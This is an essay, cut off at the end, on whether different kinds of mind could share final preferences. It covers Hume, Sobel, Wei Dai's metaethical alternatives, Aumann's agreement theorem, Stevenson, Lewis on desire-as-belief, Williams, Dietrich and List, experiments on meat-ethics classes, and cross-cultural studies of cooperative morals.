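# Whether Different Kinds of Mind Can Share Preferences, and How Far Values Converge

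## What it means for two minds to share a preference

Value convergence is the process by which different agents come to want the same things for their own sake, through argument, reflection or evolution. How far it could go is a question in metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral and evaluative judgements are and what, if anything, makes them correct. Human values sometimes converge, as when people who begin a dispute on opposite sides end it wanting the same outcome. It is much less clear whether this depends on something peculiar to human psychology or could also happen with a creature that evolved elsewhere or with an artificial agent.

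David Hume gave an early, compact statement of the problem in a letter to Francis Hutcheson, professor of moral philosophy at Glasgow, on March 16, 1740. Hume was preparing the third volume of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, on morals, and wanted Hutcheson's advice. He copied out a passage arguing that to call an action vicious is only to have a feeling of blame, which arises "from the particular constitution of your nature", and asked whether he had put this too strongly. Vice and virtue would then be like sounds and colours, perceptions in the mind and not qualities in the object. Hume wished he could avoid the conclusion that if morality rests on sentiment, it concerns only human nature and human life. If it rested on reason, it would hold for every rational creature, but with sentiments only experience, he wrote, "can assure us that the sentiments are the same." Nobody has such experience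 of beings superior to us, and Hume doubted that we could ascribe any sentiments to them.

In the *Treatise*, Hume describes his opponents, the moral rationalists, as believing in fitnesses of things that are "the same to every rational being that considers them" and that bind God as much as any human. On his own account, reason helps by establishing the facts we need before we can judge a person, but it cannot produce the judgment alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* concludes that not every rational being can make moral evaluations, and that a purely rational being without feelings, if there is one, could not make them. Hume was more confident that humans share moral feelings. He later wrote in his second *Enquiry* that the final verdict probably depends on an inner feeling "which nature has made universal" in our species. He claimed only that reasoning cannot tell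 us whether other minds feel differently from us, not that they do.

### Preferences and kinds of mind

Hume was writing about moral verdicts, but the same question arises for wants of every sort. A preference is a disposition to rank one possible outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "agent A prefers X to Y". Because they are comparative, they differ from desires: someone can desire both tea and coffee and still prefer one. They are subjective in that they belong to some agent, individual or collective, so a claim that X is simply better than Y does not report a preference. The definition does not require the agent to be conscious or have feelings. This is useful here, because it would be awkward for a definition to rule out preferences in very strange minds.

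Scholars disagree about how to define a preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining it by choice, without reference to mental states, but according to the encyclopedia most economists did not adopt his proposal. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that a preference in economics is a total evaluation, a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) disputes this and argues that economics needs no explicit definition of the kind Hausman wants. Perhaps that is true of economics, but anyone who asks whether a Martian shares our preferences needs a definition. Defining preference by choice alone would work badly here, because two agents can make the same choice while caring about different things.

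Most preferences are for means. A final preference is for something for its own sake, while an instrumental preference is for something the agent believes will bring about something else she wants. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she means to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Two people who both ask for the wood may therefore share no final preference, while two people who both want shelter may ask for different materials because they disagree about which will withstand a storm. New information can settle that disagreement, but it doesn't directly change whether someone wants shelter or a sculpture. An older edition of the entry gives a plainer example, in which consumers prefer drinking coffee to drinking tea and merchants prefer stocking it, so "they prefer coffee" is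 true of both groups but describes two different preferences.

Agents can also fail to share a preference without disagreeing. Economists usually assume that an agent can rank any two options, but real agents have gaps in their preferences. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Someone who does rank these neither agrees nor disagrees with her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that can be filled in exactly one way, typically because the agent has not yet thought hard enough, from gaps that could be filled in several ways and gaps that cannot be filled at all. If many of our gaps can be filled in several ways, then two people with identical preferences today could both reflect without error and end up with different preferences.

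A kind of mind is a class of minds with the same basic motivational makeup, whatever their individual histories. "Makeup" here means the drives, emotions, sources of reward, and ways of learning to like and dislike things from which preferences develop. It excludes final preferences themselves, because otherwise minds of one kind would want the same things by definition. A kind of mind need not coincide with a species. Hume's phrase "constitution of your nature" is close to this idea, and he assumed that all human beings share one such constitution, which is a substantial assumption about psychology.

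### Several ways to want the same thing

Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, drew most of the distinctions needed to say that two agents want the same thing. He was replying to the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. Sobel thinks Smith has not shown this.

If a cake is cut unevenly and you and I both want you to have the larger slice, we want the same state of the world. If each of us wants the larger slice for himself, we want different states of the world, but our desires have the same self-regarding content, because each of us describes what he wants by reference to himself, as "that I get the larger slice". Philosophers call this *de se* content. Smith has this sort of match in mind, and Sobel's simplest illustration is a world in which every rational agent desires only its own pleasure.

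When two minds each want the same thing for themselves, their agreement does nothing to prevent conflict and may cause it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant recalls Francis I of France pledging to the Emperor Charles V that whatever his brother Charles wished, he wished too. Both wanted Milan. Kant argued that when people each pursue their own welfare, their aims may happen to fit together but cannot yield a law for everybody. The narrower lesson here is that proof that an alien species had come to value exactly what we value would not yet be good news if each member wanted those things for itself.

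Shared preferences can also be more or less specific. Two people might both want to hear the Rolling Stones' *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they might both want to listen to music. Sobel calls the first agreement thicker. He suspects that some very thin agreement can always be found, perhaps among all rational agents, who may all want to live a good life or to avoid mistakes. Such thin agreement is not very interesting and would not bring moral agreement with it, while thick agreement among all rational agents would be very surprising. A defender of convergence might respond to an apparent disagreement by describing the preferences so vaguely that the parties agree. To prevent this, anyone who claims that minds converge should say in advance how specific the agreement is, and whether it covers all objects of desire, most, or only a few.

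Differences in taste look like a decisive objection to any thick convergence, since no amount of information or clear thinking seems likely to bring everyone to prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith replies by counting a person's likings among her circumstances. He prefers beer to wine, but he can agree with a wine drinker that if he were in her position, liking wine, he would have a reason to visit the good wine bar. The two could then share a conditional preference about what to do if one likes beer and what to do if one likes wine.

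Whether the reply works depends on the preference. Sobel borrows a distinction from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. His dislike is a taste, a preference that a person would not want satisfied if they lost it. He also wants not to be cruel, even in a case where he has come to want to be. This is an ideal, something a person wants to live by even if they stop wanting to. Tastes fit Smith's conditional form easily, but ideals do not, because people with different ideals will want different things for themselves in the same imagined circumstances, including circumstances in which their likings have changed.

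To agree fully in Smith's sense, agents must agree on which of their preferences are mere tastes, and must also have the same ideals. They could agree more easily if none of them had any ideals and everyone simply wanted to indulge whatever liking came along, but Sobel argues that Smith cannot mean this. Not all ideals are moral. Some people want to dress fashionably even in a future where they no longer care about fashion, but don't think others are immoral or irrational for not doing the same. Gibbard calls such ideals existential, meaning that they are choices about what kind of person to be that the chooser does not regard as rationally required. Full convergence would therefore take much more than agreement about right and wrong, because existential ideals would also have to disappear or turn out to be rationally required after all.

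The weakest thing that might be called convergence is agreement about what each agent has reason to do. If everyone accepts that a person's reasons depend on what that person would want after deliberating properly, they can all agree that you have a reason to order the chocolate and I have a reason to order the vanilla. Sobel compares such claims to claims about how red wine affects someone's body. The effect varies from person to person, but the method of finding out need not, and anyone can be right or wrong about anyone else. This is agreement in belief. Two minds with nothing else in common could reach it, and their final preferences could still differ without limit.

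Two people's preferences about the same thing can match in one of these senses and differ in another. Suppose, setting historical accuracy aside, that Francis and Charles each want to rule Milan for its own sake. Their preferences have the same self-regarding content, and the match is fairly thick because it is specific to one city, but they want incompatible states of the world. One of Charles's generals, who wants Charles to have Milan and has no wish to rule anything, wants the same state of the world as Charles but lacks the self-regarding match. Now suppose that Francis thinks a king of France ought to hold Milan and wants himself to pursue it even if he stops caring, while Charles merely likes the place and would rather stay at home if his ambition fades. Their preferences looked identical, but Francis's is an ideal and Charles's is a taste. They might still agree that, as things stand,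 each has a reason to raise an army.

Defenders of convergence usually make a claim about idealisation, that is, about what an agent would want with full information, vivid imagination and no errors of reasoning. Few of them think that agents already want the same things. Smith requires the agent to have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and to deliberate correctly, free of depression and similar disturbances and with some concern that her desires be coherent and justified. These conditions do not specify any conclusion she must reach. Sobel points out that one could guarantee convergence by refusing to count anyone as having deliberated properly until she wanted the approved things, but that convergence would not be evidence about minds.

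### The range of possible answers

How much convergence should one expect, then, if agents of every kind reflected as well as they could? Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on philosophical questions about rationality, sets out the options in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. He does not argue for one of them; he finds all six plausible and wants to convey his uncertainty. In plain words they are these:

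1. Nearly all intelligent beings come to share values. There are facts about what one should prefer, and species that manage to build civilisations across galaxies tend to discover them. Agents that want nothing but paperclips turn up now and then and remain marginal.
2. Intelligent beings share some values and keep others of their own. The facts exist, and most minds have a part that can discover them and be moved by them, but that part is not in full control, so each mind settles on a compromise.
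3. There are no facts about what everyone should value. There are only facts about how to turn drives, emotions and muddled intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There are no facts of that sort either. Reflection still leads each individual to a stable result, which that individual can reasonably call their real values.
5. Reflection does not settle even that much. Where a person ends up may depend on the order in which they met the arguments, or on whether they had a cup of coffee before they started.
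6. There are no normative facts at all, not even about what is rational. It might turn out, for instance, that no single theory of how to make decisions beats every other in every situation.

Only the first two give a reason to expect every kind of mind to share final preferences. If the only facts are about how to turn drives into preferences, then what a mind should end up wanting depends on the drives it began with, and the kind of mind matters a great deal. Wei Dai distinguished this from the view that reflection settles each individual's values, in reply to a reader who saw little difference between the two. If such facts exist, Wei Dai answered, there are wrong ways to reflect, so someone could arrive at a perfectly stable set of values that was still wrong for them. Without such facts, a stable set of values could not be wrong. And if reflection could lead the same person to several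 different sets of values, the question of whether two people would agree after reflecting has no single answer.

Wei Dai's list is about what to value. He sets aside cooperation and compromise, and says the first alternative does not cover a case where most intelligent beings merge their preferences through some grand bargain. Parties to a bargain may act on a common plan while each still wants what it wanted before.

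The list also sorts the possibilities by which normative facts exist, but minds might share values for other reasons. In the discussion under *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, one commenter says that evolution could produce similar preferences across the universe, and another that the processes that produce intelligent beings may work under similar constraints. In either case, minds would agree because of how they came to exist, and an agent built in some other way might not share their preferences.

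A further proposal there, from a commenter, is that there are no facts about what all intelligent beings should value, but there are facts about what humans should value, and most humans would have similar preferences once those preferences were consistent. Wei Dai regarded this as a subdivision of his fourth and fifth alternatives. The commenter replied that denying such facts for intelligent beings in general differs substantively from denying them for humans as well. The commenter seems to be right where shared preferences are concerned, because the proposal predicts wide agreement among humans but gives no reason to expect it beyond them. It is also the proposal closest to the view of Hume, who thought human sentiment was uniform enough to support a common morality and had no evidence about the sentiments of nonhuman minds.

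## How an argument can change what someone wants

Arguments usually change what someone wants by changing what they believe. A person who learns that a means will not work, or that it has a drawback she had overlooked, stops wanting it, though her final preferences can stay the same. Evidence can therefore help people agree when they differ only about means, like the two who wanted shelter but asked for different materials. The same evidence can also lead people with different final preferences to disagree, even if they had agreed until then.

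### Three agents and one policy

Suppose a policy will lead to outcome P with probability p and otherwise to outcome Q, and that doing nothing is worth 0. Agents A and B value P at +10 and Q at −10. Agent C values them the other way round. Each agent favours the policy if its expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability) is above zero. For A and B this is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. For C it is 10 − 20p. A has seen evidence that P is likely and believes p is 0.8, while B and C have not seen it and believe p is 0.4. A then shows them the evidence, and both move to 0.8.

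| Agent | Value of P | Value of Q | Policy before the evidence | Policy after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | −10 | +6 | +6 |
| B | +10 | −10 | −2 | +6 |
| C | −10 | +10 | +2 | −6 |

B now supports the policy, and C, who used to support it, opposes it. Nobody reasoned badly, and nobody's final preferences changed. A has gained one ally and lost another, so a vote among the three would still pass the policy two to one.

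A and C had been on the same side only because they disagreed about the facts. Whatever probability p they agree on, one will expect to gain from the policy exactly what the other expects to lose, so they will be opposed unless p is 0.5, when neither cares. If A knew C's values in advance, A would do better to show the evidence only to B.

Even between A and B, the evidence works only because the example makes them alike in other ways. Their preferences must not be self-regarding. Suppose each wants a new hospital for his own town. If P is that A's town gets the hospital and Q is that B's town gets it, then B values P at −10 and Q at +10, as C does.

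They also need similar starting probabilities. Evidence that moves someone from 0.4 to 0.8 multiplies the odds on P by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. If B had started at 0.1, the same evidence would have taken B only to 0.4, where the policy is still worth −2. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would take B to 0.8, so different starting points may only delay agreement. But they can prevent it if there isn't enough evidence, or if B starts certain that P cannot happen.

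Finally, A and B need the same attitude to risk. B might rank the outcomes as A does, with P first, doing nothing second and Q last, but be far more afraid of Q and value it at −50. Economists usually represent caution through the values they assign to outcomes. At a probability of 0.8, the policy is then worth 8 − 10 = −2 to B, so B votes against it despite accepting everything A says about the facts.

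### Why agreement theorems stop at beliefs

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if rational agents begin with the same prior probabilities, and the probability each now gives to some event is common knowledge, they must all give that event the same probability. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Edge's online essay *The Convergence of Belief Change* gives an informal version in which rational agents form beliefs from different private information, and those beliefs change and eventually coincide as they gradually become common knowledge.

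To prove this, let E be everything that is common knowledge between A and B. E leaves open several states of information that A might be in, but A must give P the same probability, a, in all of them, because A's probability is itself common knowledge. A's probability for P given E alone is an average over those states, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, B's probability for P given E alone is b. But A and B started with the same priors, so they must give P the same probability given E alone, and a equals b.

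This reasoning does not carry over to final preferences, because it needs a common starting point and agents with different final preferences do not have one. More basically, A's confidence that P will happen is evidence for C, since A may have seen something that C has not, but A's liking for P is no evidence that P is worth having by C's own standards. A and C could therefore satisfy every condition of the theorem, agree that p is 0.8, know each other's values perfectly, and still differ as much as the last column of the table shows. Edge adds that, even for beliefs, the theorem does not apply where agents are irrational.

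### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In an essay written in 1941 and included in *Facts and Values*, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963) distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours, or favours less, so that their attitudes cannot both be satisfied. In both cases, Stevenson adds, neither person is content to leave the other's belief or attitude unchanged. Two friends who want to dine together, but at different restaurants, disagree in attitude. Two people who disagree about whether most voters will favour a tax disagree only in belief. Their beliefs are about voters' attitudes, but their own attitudes to the tax need not be opposed.

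Stevenson thought that moral arguments typically involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, and that the disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. His main example is a dispute over wages. A union wants higher pay and the company does not, and they also disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant even if it is true, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude to wages now. The argument ends if the company comes to favour the higher wage, although the two sides may still disagree about the cost of living, but it continues if they agree on every fact either has raised and still want different wages.

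Argument can change attitudes because attitudes often depend on beliefs. A child who comes to believe that a live coal will burn stops wanting to touch it. B was persuaded in the same way, since the child already disliked being burned and has learned something about coals. Stevenson's word "attitude" covers both final and instrumental preferences, but his example shows only that beliefs can change instrumental ones.

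According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Stevenson held that attitudes can also affect beliefs, as when people who want one more beer form convenient beliefs about when the pub closes. In the three-agent example, C accepts the evidence at once, but a real agent in C's position would like the policy and so have a motive to find fault with evidence against it. People with different final preferences may therefore disagree even about the facts.

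Stevenson said it is logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, having made no error and left out no evidence, and still disagree in attitude because they differ in temperament, early training or social status. He declined to say how likely this is. He thought it useful to assume that agreement in attitude always follows agreement in belief, because this keeps people looking for factual disagreements they have missed, but he also thought that nothing we know makes the assumption probable. Where reasoning fails, people still have other means of changing each other's attitudes, such as impassioned oratory.

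### Whether desires could be beliefs about the good

If desiring something were just believing it to be good, the gap between belief and attitude would close. A and C would then disagree about which outcome is good, a question of fact that they could in principle settle by sharing evidence and argument. Followers of Hume deny that desire works this way. *Doing What Is Best*, a paper on practical rationality, quotes the American philosopher David Lewis's statement of their position, that desires alone move us and that we are disposed to do what will serve them according to our beliefs. Lewis defended the Humean side in papers of 1988 and 1996 by expressing a simple version of the opposing view in the language of decision theory and arguing that it leads to contradiction. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, describe his target, the Desire-as-Belief thesis, as the claim that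 a rational agent desires something to the extent that she believes it to be good.

A simplified form of the argument needs only a little arithmetic. Let X be something the agent might desire and let G be the proposition that X is good. On a scale from 0 to 1, the thesis requires that

desire for X = probability of G.

In the decision theory Lewis used, the agent works out how much she desires X by supposing X true and asking how good things would then be. Learning that X is true should therefore not change how much she desires it. By the thesis, it should not change the probability of G either, so X and G must be independent and stay independent whatever she learns.

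X and G will not stay independent. Suppose they start out independent, each with a probability of 1/2, so the four combinations (both true, only X, only G, neither) have a probability of 1/4 each. The agent then learns that at least one is true, which rules out "neither" and leaves three combinations with a probability of 1/3 each. G is true in two of them, so its probability is now 2/3. But if she then learned that X is true, the probability of G would fall to 1/2. Her desire for X would therefore have to be both 2/3 and 1/2 at the same time.

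The best-known reply is that opponents of Hume never needed the thesis in this form. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes instead that a rational person's desire for a thing equals its expected goodness, which he notes is consistent with decision theory. In the example, the relevant figure is the probability of G supposing X is true, which is 1/2 both before and after the new information. *Desire Expectation Invariance*, a later defence of Broome's proposal, argues that the case for that proposal also supports a form of Desire-as-Belief with several levels of goodness instead of two.

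Other critics dispute the proof itself. Campbell argues in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* that it depends on an assumption that is false by Lewis's own principles. According to *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, an opponent of Hume could also escape the refutation by adopting causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they cause, or by holding that it applies only to agents far more idealised than any real one.

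I think Broome's reply keeps Lewis's result from settling the question, but it gives only limited support to convergence. Broome says that Humeans and their opponents should both accept his principle. If so, the principle cannot show that beliefs about goodness produce desires, since a Humean can accept it while holding that an agent regards whatever she already wants as good. Hájek and Pettit explore another way to avoid Lewis's result. They treat goodness as indexical, so that what is good depends partly on the judging agent's mental state. Lewis's result and others like it then no longer apply, but A and C could both be right about what is good, each relative to their own mental state, and still want opposite things.

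### Deliberating from what one already wants

Even if desires are not beliefs, an argument might still change someone's final preferences. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described how in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). His subject was reasons for action, and he held that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it connects in the right way with motivations she already has. In later work he required a "sound deliberative route" from those motivations to the action.

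He calls the full collection of a person's motivations S. It includes desires, dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, patterns of emotional reaction, personal loyalties and long-term projects, none of which need be selfish. Not everything in S gives a reason. A man who wants a gin and tonic, and believes the petrol in front of him is gin, has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. Telling him it is petrol changes what he wants to do by correcting his belief.

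On Williams's account, deliberation includes more than finding means to an end. People also work out how to satisfy several desires by taking them in order, ask which of two conflicting desires matters more to them, and decide what would count as getting what they want. For example, someone who wants an entertaining evening might settle on a concert. The concert would be her entertaining evening, whereas the bus she takes there is only a means of getting to it. Her general preference has become more specific, and a friend's argument could have led her to that choice. Another person could start from the same general preference, reason just as well, and settle on playing cards.

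Williams also gives imagination a large role. Someone may want a change because she has never pictured concretely what it would be like, and may lose the desire once she does, whether on her own or through someone else's persuasion. Imagination can also create new desires. He therefore warns against treating S, a person's set of motivations, as fixed.

On this view, an argument has to start from motivations the person already has. Williams gives the example of Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride requires it. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing in his motivations would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family would not withdraw their claim if they learned this, so they must mean that he has a reason to enlist whatever he wants.

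Williams asks what it would mean for Owen to come to believe that he has a reason to enlist, even though nothing he already wants gives him one. Moving speeches might convert him, but a defender of such reasons needs Owen to acquire the motivation by considering the matter correctly, and he has no motivation from which that deliberation could begin. Williams concludes that claims about such reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, such as that things would be better if Owen enlisted. If he is right, an argument that moves one mind need not move another that starts from different motivations.

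It is hard to say where deliberation ends. Williams admits that there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought, inspiration and conversion, and he regards this vagueness as a merit of the theory because practical reasoning is vague. But the vagueness also makes it hard to measure how far argument can change what someone wants. If vividly imagining a soldier's life counts as deliberating, then perhaps deliberation could have led Owen from affection for his family to the army, and one can hardly rule that out by inspecting his current desires. The more we count as deliberation, the more final preferences argument can change, but the less clear it is that reasoning changed them.

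### Making a new property count

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) offers a formal model of something close to this. In rational choice theory, the standard account of decision in economics, an agent may change her preferences among actions when she learns more about their likely outcomes, as B and C did. But the theory takes her fundamental preferences, those among fully described outcomes, as given and fixed. Dietrich and List want to explain how these fundamental preferences could change as well.

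In their model, an agent attends to some properties of her options and ignores others. The set of properties that currently motivate her is her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. Her preference between two options x and y follows from the two together:

x is at least as good as y for her in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}.

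Their example is a choice among four cakes, each either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The agent's weighing relation ranks {sweet, healthy} first, then {healthy}, then {sweet}, then the empty set. If both properties motivate her, she ranks the cakes in that order. If only sweetness does, she prefers any sweet cake to any cake that isn't sweet, and is indifferent to whether a cake is healthy. If neither does, she is indifferent among all four.

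Persuasion can then work by making a property matter to someone. For example, an agent who is thinking only about sweetness prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that is not sweet. A friend then brings up the agent's health. If health now motivates her, her preference reverses, because her weighing relation ranks {healthy} above {sweet}. The friend need not have told her anything new, since she may have known which cake was healthy but not cared at that moment.

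Suppose she has a brother who also thinks only about sweetness, but who finds healthy food joyless and whose weighing relation puts {sweet} above {sweet, healthy}. They agree about every cake on the table until the friend speaks. Then she wants the sweet, healthy one and he wants the sweet, unhealthy one. The friend's remark makes their preferences diverge, just as A's evidence made A's and C's diverge.

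The model does limit persuasion. Dietrich and List derive it from two conditions. The first is that an agent is indifferent between options that match in all the properties that motivate her. The second is that when further properties begin to motivate her, her preference between two options that have none of those further properties stays the same. An arguer therefore can't change her preference between two options by dwelling on a property that neither has. Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences satisfy both conditions exactly when those preferences fit the formula, provided that for any two motivational states she could be in, she could also be in the state containing just the properties common to both. Further assumptions would make the model easier to test. For example, if at most three properties can motivate an agent at a time, she can sort her options into no more than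 eight levels, one for each combination of those properties.

The friend has arguably changed a final preference, since the sister now wants the healthy cake because it is healthy, and she did not before. But her weighing relation has not changed, and one could say that she had the same final preferences all along. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares the model with multi-attribute utility theory, an approach from applied decision analysis in which people's ultimate preferences are between combinations of properties. On that reading, the friend helped her act on a preference she already had.

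Dietrich and List argue against the related suggestion that every such change is a response to new information. An agent who learned strictly by the rules of probability would already have given some probability to every relevant outcome, so she could never become aware of one for the first time. She would also never show the inconsistency over time that comes from a change in preferences. This is a good objection to treating all persuasion as providing information, but it does not settle whether an agent's final preferences lie in the weighing relation.

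Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to say why a property comes to motivate someone, whether through attention, understanding, emotion or mere awareness. After a bout of gallstones, a person may begin to choose food for its healthiness and stop caring how rich it tastes, without having heard any argument. A property can also stop motivating someone. Dietrich and List cite Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donors in Britain with paid donors in the United States, which suggested that someone who attends to the payment may lose sight of the benefit to others. In this model, an advertisement could have all the same effects as an argument. Telling the two apart would require a standard for which properties ought to count. Dietrich and List show how to write such a standard into the model, but they do not defend one.

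### Experiments on ethics classes

Until recently there was little evidence about whether philosophical argument changes what people do, and most of it was discouraging. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2013), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reviewed two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities whose data he could re-analyse. Together they suggested that ethics teaching has no overall effect on behaviour, but he thought the research was too limited to support much of a conclusion. The donation studies are also a weak test of arguments for giving, because an ethics class may not cover any.

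Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then ran a better test, in a study also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They wanted to measure how ordinary philosophy teaching affects real choices, rather than rely on laboratory tasks or students' accounts of themselves. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of charitable giving. Each group read a philosophy article on its topic, could watch a related video, and had a 50-minute discussion with teaching assistants. The article on meat was a defence of vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, according to an earlier, tentative report on 1,143 undergraduates at the University of California, Riverside (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2019).

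Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reported preliminary results in which meat's share of meal-plan spending fell from 52% to 45% among students who had taken the class on meat, with no sign of a rebound during the two months for which the researchers had data. That is a fall of about an eighth, which is a lot for one reading and one discussion. But it is an average, and would be the same whether a few students had given up meat or many had cut back a little.

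The result has held up in further work. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tried to extend and conceptually replicate it with 730 students in three large philosophy classes. All of them read Rachels and took part in small-group discussions, and half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. The students ate less meat afterwards. The paper also cites a separate controlled study by Jalil and colleagues (2020), in which students bought less meat after exposure to material on the ethics of eating it. These studies count against the view that moral argument never changes behaviour. However, they cover only one topic, and nothing comparable in this literature shows that a class on charity makes students give more.

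*Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* acknowledges that it remains unclear which aspect of the teaching influenced behaviour. Some students may have already cared about animal suffering and learned how much of it farms cause, which would have changed only an instrumental preference. Others may have known the facts for years and begun to think of them when choosing lunch, as Dietrich and List's model would allow. Others may have noticed that people they respected disapproved of meat. To find out whether the argument changed anyone's final preferences, researchers would need to know what the students cared about before they read it, and in particular whether it influenced any who had never cared what happened to animals.

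## How far human beings share values

If an argument has to start from what a person already cares about, how widely it can persuade people depends on how much they have in common. Hume assumed that all human beings share a single constitution. A more recent argument from biology supports him, at least about the machinery from which wants develop. Whether people with the same machinery end up with the same values is a separate question, and anthropologists and psychologists have collected a good deal of evidence on it.

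### Why complex machinery is common to a species

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that there is a single human nature, even though everyone except identical twins has a unique set of genes. Their argument rests on complex adaptations, which are systems of interlocking parts that natural selection has built to solve some problem. These include the liver and, in their view, many of the mechanisms behind human social life. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. If the necessary genes differed much from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit a complete set.

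Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, gives the arithmetic in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Suppose an adaptation needs six genes and one person in ten carries each, independently of the others. The chance that someone has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A person with a single copy of each would pass the full set to only about one child in 64, so selection can hardly favor the combination. But if 99% of people carry each gene, about 94% have all six.

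Evolution avoids the difficulty by adding one gene at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful alone. Once nearly everybody has A, a gene B that works only alongside A becomes useful too. By the time the machinery is elaborate, almost every member of the species has it. A commenter under the essay objects that B can start to spread when only 20% carry A, because selection still favors B, though five times more weakly. That is right for two genes, but a sixth gene that needed five others, each at 20%, would be useful in only one carrier in 3,125, so the objection is weak for elaborate machinery.

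Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of the remaining genetic variety to disease. Parasites adapt to their hosts' proteins, so parents benefit from having children whose proteins differ from their own. They compare people to three houses that have the same floor plan but are built of wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot eat the other two. They also cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation lies within local groups and only 7% between "races", which makes it unlikely that ethnic groups have different psychological designs.

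The argument allows some exceptions. Males and females can differ in design because neither ever displaces the other. An aggressive type and a timid type may also coexist if each does better when rare. Even then, Tooby and Cosmides expect every member of the species to carry the machinery for both types, with an environmental cue or a single gene selecting between them. They reason that reshuffling would break up any larger set of genes that only some members had.

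If Tooby and Cosmides are right, human beings have one kind of mind, with the same basic motivational makeup, but they need not want the same things. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish innate psychology, which they take to be universal, from manifest psychology, which varies because the same mechanisms receive different inputs. Similarly, diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen.

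Differences of degree can still be large. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same mechanism for regulating aggression, but that some people inherit a lower threshold and so become aggressive more easily. Similarly, one of Yudkowsky's commenters says that nearly everyone can feel pity, but that the amount varies greatly and some people feel none. Such differences can reverse a preference. Suppose two employers both care about family and fairness, and each must give a job to either a nephew or a better-qualified stranger. If one gives family a weight of 3 and fairness a weight of 2, and the other reverses these weights, they will choose differently even though they care about the same things.

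Another commenter points out that people's shared psychology may set them against one another. If evolution has led everyone to promote their own ends, people may be like Francis I and Charles V, who fought each other because they both wanted Milan.

Yudkowsky supports his conclusion with the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and becoming sexually jealous. But Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) note in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* that Brown's book gives no data, so his claims are hypotheses that still need evidence.

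### Cooperative morals in 60 societies, and then in 256

Curry and colleagues hold that morality is a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation. They predicted that seven kinds of cooperative behaviour would count as morally good wherever they occur: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

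They used ethnographies from the Human Relations Area Files, covering 60 societies that anthropologists had chosen to represent the world's regions. For each society, the archive holds at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. From 603 sources they took 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and coded whether each described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, the behaviour was described as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one ethnographer admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

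This agreement is impressive, and it counts against the view, close to one John Locke expressed in 1690, that any moral rule honoured in one place is despised in another. But the coding was generous, since a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. Two of the authors did the first round of coding, and they agreed only moderately with a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, before the three discussed their differences. The theory can also accommodate exceptions, because it allows people to condemn one form of cooperation when it conflicts with another. In a published comment, the psychologist Paul Bloom said he was unsure what would falsify it.

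Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. They listed words and phrases for each of the seven morals, such as "gallant" for heroism and "split the difference" for fairness, and measured how often these appeared in 9,653 paragraphs. They then checked the method against the earlier hand coding.

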